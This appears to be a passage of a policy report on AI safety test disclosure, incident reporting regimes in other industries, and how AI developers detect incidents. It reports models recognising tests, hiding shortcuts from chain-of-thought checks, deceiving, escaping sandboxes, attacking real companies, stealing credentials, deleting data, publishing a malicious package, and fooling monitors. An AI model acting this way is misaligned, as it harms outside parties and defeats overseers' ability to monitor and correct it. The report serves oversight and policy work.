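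The comparison is even harder because models may suspect that they are being tested. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed this suspicion more often than those of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic acknowledged this made the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model being better at recognizing tests. Anthropic could examine this by publishing separate rates for transcripts with and without signs of suspicion, although a model may also suspect a test without any sign of it in the transcript.

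Readers can learn things from individual events that a rate does not show. In its report on the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. With a description of the files and the flaw, outsiders could judge that rating.

### A training mistake at Google

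A change in training can make a test result look better while hiding the behavior being tested. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a task instead of doing it properly. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought too. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

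If Google had measured shortcuts only by searching the chain of thought, it would have reported a large improvement, because the model had partly learned to stop writing about what it was doing. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

If training has put pressure on a model's reasoning, any test that relies on reading that reasoning provides weaker evidence. This includes counting how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. A test report should therefore state whether training put pressure on the reasoning, even by accident. It should also compare what the model wrote with what it did, as Google was able to do. Google deserves credit for publishing the mistake, because outsiders would have had almost no way to discover it.

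### The model OpenAI did not release

A model that fails its safety tests may never get a system card, because the developer may never release it.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

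The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. But the press account leaves out most of what a test report should contain. "More deception" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 30%, and the comparison could be with any earlier model. Readers would also want to know which standard GPT-6.1 Astra missed and whether OpenAI had set it before the tests.

These details would also help people judge the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The most informative comparison would show how both models did on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and what OpenAI changed in between. Other developers could learn from it too, since they may be about to make the same mistake in training.

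### How indices grade developers

Several organizations grade developers on their openness or safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, and seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

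| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The broad ranking is probably more reliable than small differences in score. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The evidence also predates the July break-in at Hugging Face.

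The grade for information sharing covers a company's disclosures, its position on AI regulation, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself had organized. A company could therefore publish excellent test reports and still lose marks for its political positions.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examines what developers publish after a model is in use. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organizations. It rated the leading organizations and the rest of the field separately on four practices. It found that the leaders had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the others limited progress. It concluded that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know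 how common harms and serious incidents are. Those rates would show whether safety tests had predicted anything useful. The ratings are coarse, and the report's summary tables give two different ratings for how well the rest of the field shares usage information.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers produce, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers added new indicators and graded some companies for the first time. The index also covers many subjects besides safety, such as training data and computing power, so IBM's high score does not mean that its models are safer or better tested.

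All three indices rely heavily on what companies choose to publish or tell the graders, so they are much better at revealing that a company has left something out than that a published number is wrong.

### How outsiders can check the results

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also judge whether a company follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the whole company, including its internal models.

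In a proposal published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors at this level depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

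At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would have to take progressively fewer assumptions on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet and call for research and trials to develop the methods.

An auditor could begin checking Anthropic's 3.1% figure by reading and rescoring a random sample of transcripts. With deeper access, the auditor could run scenarios Anthropic had never seen, search the training data for the original scenarios, and compare the tests Anthropic started against those it published. The last two checks are important because even a perfect set of transcripts would not reveal whether Anthropic had trained on the test or dropped another test with embarrassing results.

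Developers describe outside testing more cautiously. In a report on practices at its member companies, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that in "appropriate contexts" third-party assessments may help confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise. This leaves the company to decide when an outside check is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures, and companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. METR's Mythos 5.2 summary doesn't meet that standard because Anthropic could edit its text, although METR disclosed this.

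An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and withdraw the conclusion when those conditions are no longer met. They also propose combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. This would require many more qualified auditors than exist today. It would also require safeguards, such as standard contract terms and disclosure of payments, to keep companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

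### Paperwork and the incentive not to test

One objection to these practices is that they reward good paperwork. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their STREAM standard even if its tests are badly flawed, because it covers only the reporting. Brundage and colleagues likewise worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Documentation also takes time that safety teams could spend finding problems.

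Good design can reduce this burden. McCaslin and colleagues ask for specific facts, such as the qualifications of the people who wrote the test questions, because general prompts tend to get vague answers. They found that a few sentences could satisfy many of the criteria. A company that can't easily state which version of a model it tested, or how many attempts it made, probably has a problem with the test as well as the report.

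A more serious objection is that disclosure may discourage testing. A company that finds deception in its models and publishes the results will get bad headlines, while a competitor that never tested for it has nothing to publish. Arnold and Llerena raised the same problem about California's requirement to summarize risk assessments. Indices can offset this disincentive a little by giving low grades for missing tests. The Future of Life Institute, for example, criticized xAI for having no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

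Minimum testing rules would address the problem more directly, because a company could not avoid bad results by choosing not to test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to be reproducible, measure what they claim to measure and produce results that apply outside the test. The rules should specify the risks a company must test for and the quality of the evidence, but not which tests to use. Models improve so quickly that a test named in a regulation could soon be too easy to be informative, as happened with the virology test.

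Periodic reports would help with the timing. If a company must report every few months on all its most capable models, it can't avoid disclosure by skipping a test before a launch or by canceling the launch. Anthropic's August risk report is a partial example, since it covers unreleased models as well as public ones. If quarterly reports had been required, OpenAI would have had to account for GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests whether or not a newspaper found out.

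## How other industries report accidents and near misses

The people closest to a failure usually know about it long before the public does, in AI as in aviation, nuclear power, medicine, automated driving and computer security. US authorities have set up a different reporting system for each of the other five fields. Some collect confidential accounts of small mistakes, while others require notice of serious harm within days or hours. People designing incident reporting for AI can learn at least as much from these systems' failures as from their successes.

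### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had discussed how low their clearance allowed them to descend. Similarly worded clearances had already confused crews at United Airlines, which had an incident that October. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that United shared the incident only within the company. In *Secret is safe*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, a former director of NASA's reporting system says instead that United did tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but that the agency did not know what to do with the information.

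The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not both police pilots and receive reports of their mistakes. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) instead.

A pilot who misreads a chart and descends below the assigned altitude can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) online or by mail. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can alert an organization able to fix it, without naming the pilot. They may phone the pilot with questions, and they combine reports about the same event. ASRS then returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. It may add an anonymous version to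 a public database, which lists the location as the fictional airport ZZZ.

If the FAA finds out about the mistake, the pilot can use the proof of filing to avoid a fine or license suspension, though the agency can still record a violation. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days, broken the rule by accident and had no violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or events that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies with the names attached.

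ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, so many people file without needing the waiver. One alert in 2023 led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger, better-placed painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for an active area. But ASRS can't order fixes, and the number of reports depends on what people notice and bother to write down.

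The system marked its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026 and is still running. In October the FAA added protection for a separate channel through which airlines and other organizations share risk assessments with the government. The public generally can't obtain this material through freedom-of-information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The protection doesn't cover possible crimes, intentional falsification or reckless conduct.

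### The close calls near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had years of data on close encounters there. FlightGlobal reported that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that the data covered 944,179 commercial operations from October 2021 to December 2024. That is about 16 close encounters per 1,000 operations, and about one of the closest kind per 11,000.

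The larger figure is less alarming than it sounds, because aircraft nearly a mile apart may be in no danger and controllers at this airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of jets by eye. Where the encounters happened was more informative than how many there were. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined radar data after the crash, it found several clusters of encounters, including one around the accident site.

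In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress why the data had led to so little action. A data-sharing program between the FAA and the industry had access to the figures but did not actively monitor them. FAA software designed to find risky encounters generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked them for broken rules and classified none as a near midair collision. The airline could not see this data. The Army had no program to monitor its helicopters' flight data, and pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the preceding year.

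Voluntary reports had given a reasonable idea of how often the worst cases happened. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. The 85 closest encounters in the radar data average about 26 a year, although the two counts may not cover the same events. Tower controllers had also identified the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving the helicopter route. They later proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA rejected the idea, partly because the agency used that term for movement on the ground.

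The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had not analyzed the data sufficiently or acted in time. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had already conceded this in AP's *NTSB urges ban on some helicopter flights at Washington airport* (2025), saying, "The data was there."

Homendy also described a simple remedy, which was to tell helicopter operators when their aircraft set off collision alarms in airliners' cockpits. Operators were largely unaware of these alarms, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such an event. It also recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of these encounters. Some of its recommendations were still open in July 2026. In November, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation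 Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) reported that a National Academies study had found some of the hazards still present.

### Nuclear power's public notices and private exchange

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had never learned of the Ohio event.

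US nuclear plants now report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in two stages. They first notify it within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of events such as an automatic emergency shutdown, and within eight hours of some less urgent events. The eight-hour list includes conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. Within 60 days of discovering a reportable event, the operator must send a written report on the cause, the safety consequences, the corrective action and any previous similar events.

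The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes most of these notices and reports. An operator can retract a notice if later analysis shows that the event did not qualify, so it can report before it is certain. These deadlines are long-standing, but an executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due in November 2026.

Nuclear operators also share information privately through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. A plant reports an equipment failure or operating mistake to INPO, whose staff look for lessons and send them to the other plants. For the most important lessons, INPO recommends specific changes and checks on later visits whether plants have made them. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant roughly every two years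 and grade it. The grades stay confidential, but chief executives see them and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

Confidentiality limits what the public can learn about nuclear plants. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could withhold reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from a citizens' group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. Outsiders can read about an event in a plant's report to the NRC, but not how INPO judges the plant.

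This system can still fail if an operator lies. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the 1977 near miss, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressurized cooling water. The operator had assured the NRC the previous autumn that its inspections were adequate. It later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

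### Medical devices and the hidden reports

A company that makes medical devices, such as infusion pumps, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause such harm. The deadline falls to five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer.

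The FDA removes patients' identities from medical device reports and puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. A report does not count as an admission that the device caused the harm. This encourages companies to report before they know the cause, so many entries are vague or unconfirmed. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, but nobody can calculate an injury rate from them without knowing how many people use each device.

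For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-understood problems instead of individual reports. This saved its reviewers from reading thousands of nearly identical accounts, but the summaries did not go into MAUDE, the agency's public database. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries and malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

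A surgeon who checked MAUDE, the FDA's public database, would have had good reason to think the staplers were reliable. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released about two decades of its data. Manufacturers can still report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but these now go into MAUDE. This seems a sensible compromise because the FDA avoids most of the repetitive reading and the public can still see the totals.

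### Automated vehicles and the Cruise case

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some advanced driver-assistance systems if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. Since June 2025 they have had five days for crashes that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

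These triggers are easy to apply because an event such as an airbag inflating takes little judgment to identify. But they cover only crashes, so a company need not report that its robotaxi swerved and missed a child by inches. NHTSA publishes the crash data without the number of miles each company drove, and companies can ask it to withhold parts of a report as confidential. For years, Tesla had its crash descriptions withheld, so readers saw only a date, a place and a few coded details.

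On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met state and federal regulators the next day. According to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives did not mention it in the meetings. They intended to show it by playing the full video, but a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

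California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were trivial for a company that had spent billions of dollars. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it attributed the decision to cost and competition.

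Cruise filed its report by the deadline but left out what the vehicle did between first contact and its final stop, which shows that a deadline does little to guarantee a complete report. A required field for that information would have made the omission much harder, because hiding what happened would have meant writing something false.

### Cyber incidents: one report for the government, another for investors

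The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, sets up confidential reporting to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies in fields such as energy, health care and communications would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA would share reports with other federal agencies and publish only anonymous, aggregated findings.

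CIRCIA gives reporting companies unusually strong protection. Regulators may not punish a company on the basis of information they obtained solely through its report, and plaintiffs may not use the report as evidence. Regulators and plaintiffs can still use the same facts if they establish them by other means.

The main weakness so far has been delay. The law was passed after a wave of serious attacks, but it required no reports in its first four years because the reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organizations, and many companies objected to its breadth. The agency then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026.

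Since December 2023, a separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required public companies to publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025 to repeal the rule, partly because it can force companies to announce an attack before they have contained it.

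The four days start when the company decides that an attack is material, not when it discovers the attack. The SEC forbids unreasonable delay in making that decision, but a company still assessing the damage has some room to wait. Disclosures can also be too vague. In 2024 Unisys paid $4 million to settle SEC charges over filings, made before this rule, that described cyber risks as hypothetical when the company knew that intruders had already stolen data.

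### The systems side by side

The table separates the public and private parts of nuclear reporting, and the two cyber regimes, because they protect companies so differently.

| System | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers and other individuals, voluntarily | Anything unsafe, except accidents and crimes | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver | NASA; a selection goes public without names | Anonymity; no penalty for most accidental violations |
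| NRC | Nuclear plant operators | Listed events, including failures of safety systems | 1, 4 or 8 hours; written report within 60 days | NRC and mostly the public | No immunity, but operators can retract mistaken notices |
| INPO | Nuclear plant operators | Events that other plants could learn from | Set by INPO | Members, and the NRC in part | Confidentiality |
| FDA | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | 30 days or 5 working days for manufacturers; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA and the public | A report is not an admission of fault |
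| NHTSA | Companies named in its order | Crashes with the automated system on | 5 days if serious; otherwise monthly for fully automated vehicles | NHTSA and the public, with redactions | Confidential treatment of some details |
| CIRCIA (awaiting a final rule) | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Federal agencies; the public sees totals | Limits on use by regulators and in court |
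| SEC | Public companies | Cyber incidents the company judges material | 4 business days after that judgment | Everyone | None, though the attorney general can allow a delay |

### What AI can borrow

Aviation can calculate an incident rate, such as 85 dangerous encounters in 944,179 flights, but AI has no obvious equivalent. The Hugging Face break-in, in which about 700 agents ran commands on 41 machines at one company, could count as one incident, 41 or 700. A developer could count its own agent runs, such as those with internet access, and track its incident rate from month to month. Comparing that rate with a competitor's would be risky, because the two companies' runs may differ in length and difficulty. NHTSA's data has a similar gap, but a single case can still expose a defect, as when Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after the San Francisco crash to change how they behave after a collision.

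AI models also change much faster than aircraft. An airline may fly the same type of plane for decades, so a lesson about its controls stays useful. A report that arrives 60 days after an AI incident may describe a model the company has already replaced. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to preserve the lesson by separating causes in a system's development, such as its training data, from causes in its surroundings, such as its task and tools. At Hugging Face, the surroundings included impossible tasks and a shared service where isolated agents could leave messages. Those conditions could mislead the next model too, so a report on them remains useful after the model is replaced.

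Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to obtain activity logs and chains of thought, which public AI incident databases usually lack. An AI incident reporting system should keep these records, whereas ASRS destroys its original reports to protect the people who wrote them. A pilot's account of a misread chart is useful without the original form, but if the transcript is gone, investigators will find it much harder to check an account of why an AI agent stole a password.

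Disputes over what counts as an incident are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because an AI rule could define incidents by observable facts, such as whether an agent connected to a computer outside its sandbox or used a password that nobody had given it. Under the OECD definition that Ezell and colleagues use, an AI incident involves actual harm, such as injury or damage to property, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one. An agent that leaves its sandbox but causes no harm would therefore be a hazard at most. Aviation has a settled definition of an accident, but it had no objective standard for when two aircraft were too close, and the FAA's reviewers disagreed. The NTSB asked the FAA for an objective definition.

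Developers would rather keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, because broad reporting duties would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. That concern is fair, given that the FDA receives two million reports a year. But the FDA and the NRC both require reports of certain dangerous failures that hurt nobody, and the NRC does so with a fairly short list of events. The Army's experience is also evidence against relying on voluntary reporting alone. A short mandatory list, with a voluntary channel for everything else, would probably work better than either by itself.

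The Frontier Model Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must explain the cause immediately. The NRC's two-stage reporting largely solves this problem. For example, OpenAI's account of the agents' motive at Hugging Face changed between July and late August. Under a two-stage rule, the July notice would have needed only the facts of the break-in, and OpenAI could have explained the motive in the later report.

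Anonymity would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers. Replacing a company's name with ZZZ doesn't help much if readers can guess it from the details. INPO is a better model for exchange between companies, since its members know who had the failure and promise not to publicize it. The Frontier Model Forum has run a private exchange among six companies since March 2025, covering vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and says it has led to concrete safety improvements. But the Forum describes no inspections or grades like INPO's. AI developers would probably also need more outside pressure than nuclear utilities to be equally candid, because utilities seldom compete for the same customers and so have less to lose by admitting a mistake to one another.

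The ASRS model could apply more directly to individual employees of AI companies. An engineer who accidentally gives an agent too much access is in much the same position as a pilot who misreads a chart, and may report the mistake sooner to someone who can't fire them. The recipient would have to be outside the company and unable to punish the engineer. A government promise not to punish the engineer would not be enough, because the engineer probably fears the employer most.

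In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies hold back from reporting incidents because they fear plaintiffs could use a written record of harm against them. McGregor draws on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The paper suggests that governments begin with AI security incidents, where they already have experience and political support. This would cover the break-ins of 2026 but leave out cases such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide.

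CIRCIA's legal protections address McGregor's concern more directly than an ASRS-style waiver would. They let a company report an incident without giving its opponents an admission to use against it, while victims can still prove what happened from other evidence. AI rules could copy this, provided a company loses the protection if it knowingly leaves out an important fact. Such a rule would have given Cruise a strong reason to mention the dragging.

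Whoever receives the reports must also have a duty to act on them. The FAA had the radar data, pilots' reports and the controllers' proposals to move the helicopter route, but it did not move the route, and the controllers recalled getting little explanation why. A regulator that collected thousands of reports of AI near misses could ignore them just as easily. It could be required to answer each serious report in writing within, say, 90 days, stating what it will do and which other companies it has warned.

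## Finding, classifying and recording incidents inside the developer

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered break-ins that its own models had carried out up to seven months earlier. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, eight weeks after one of its teams had seen agents misusing the same internal service. Both companies already held much of the evidence, but nobody had read it or put it together.

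### How a developer finds out

The fastest way to find an incident is a live alert, in which software watches agents as they work and notifies staff of anything suspicious. Ordinary security tools look for signs such as a program probing one network port after another, while newer monitors read an agent's actions and chain of thought. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to page them at any hour for the most severe cases. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this behavior, and the monitors might take longer to catch an unfamiliar kind.

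Monitors can also miss misbehavior. The METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR said monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which are roughly equivalent to a model's chain of thought. But a chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on three break-ins its models had already committed, and the monitors missed the most worrying one because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the whole environment was a simulation. Some monitors should therefore judge an agent's actions without seeing its reasoning.

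Employees notice problems that no alert covers, but their reports achieve little unless somebody with authority acts on them. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* investigation into two such warnings. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

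Outsiders can also raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did, but they may not notice an incident. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected Anthropic's models. Even an outsider who finds traces of an agent may struggle to identify its owner. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce used data on the open web to find agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had tried, crudely and unsuccessfully, to hack a US Department of Education website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce found activity on other government sites that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

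A developer can also search old transcripts for incidents that no alert, employee or victim caught at the time. Anthropic has described such a search in unusual detail.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents. On July 27 it sent notices to the three affected organizations and to Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, and by then it had reached two of the three organizations.

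All three incidents happened in exercises like ExploitGym, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. They also stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognized at some point that the system was real but carried on.

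Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python programmers use. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

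Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six, or about one in 23,500, contained a break-in. This is a rough lower limit on the rate of break-ins. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, and Anthropic had not yet found every run with an open connection.

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its July review had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent had missed this set. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered this incident, because the error was in selecting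 which transcripts to examine.

Anthropic only then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training runs unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published these results in September and said it had notified all affected parties.

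Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* implied that the company had needed it to find them. The article is stronger on reporting laws. It points out that a duty to report begins when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive.

The January case brings the total to seven runs. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the runs were safer, because most of the extra transcripts probably came from runs with little chance of reaching an outside company. A developer that publishes an incident rate should state which runs it counted and how many of them could have produced the incident.

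### Why large searches produce false alarms

A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts would produce about 481,000 false alarms across 481 million transcripts. Even if it caught all seven real runs, only about one flag in 69,000 would be correct. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 40,000 hours to read everything flagged, or 20 years of full-time work.

A second detector can reduce the number of false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 481 false alarms remain, which one person could read in a week. In practice the mistakes may well be related, because the same misleading text can fool two similar models. Each stage can also miss real incidents, so two stages that each catch 90% of them will together catch only about 81%.

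Anthropic's first pass flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, nearly 20 times the share in this example. Flagging so many was sensible for a crude filter, because a later stage can discard false alarms but can't recover transcripts that the filter has dropped. Reading all 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people more than 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little alternative to using a model.

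The clean result gives limited reassurance. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small check, because a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The people who designed the scan also knew what those four looked like. They could better estimate what share of incidents the scan misses by planting invented incidents of many kinds among the real transcripts and counting how many it finds. Because the first pass looked for internet access, the result is also weak evidence about misconduct that stayed inside the sandbox, such as faking a test score.

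### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to find its problem without searching old transcripts. The agents' message board was in Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages without a direct internet connection. Signs of trouble in Artifactory reached different people over eight weeks.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
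| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board; agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Apparently did not reach security leaders |
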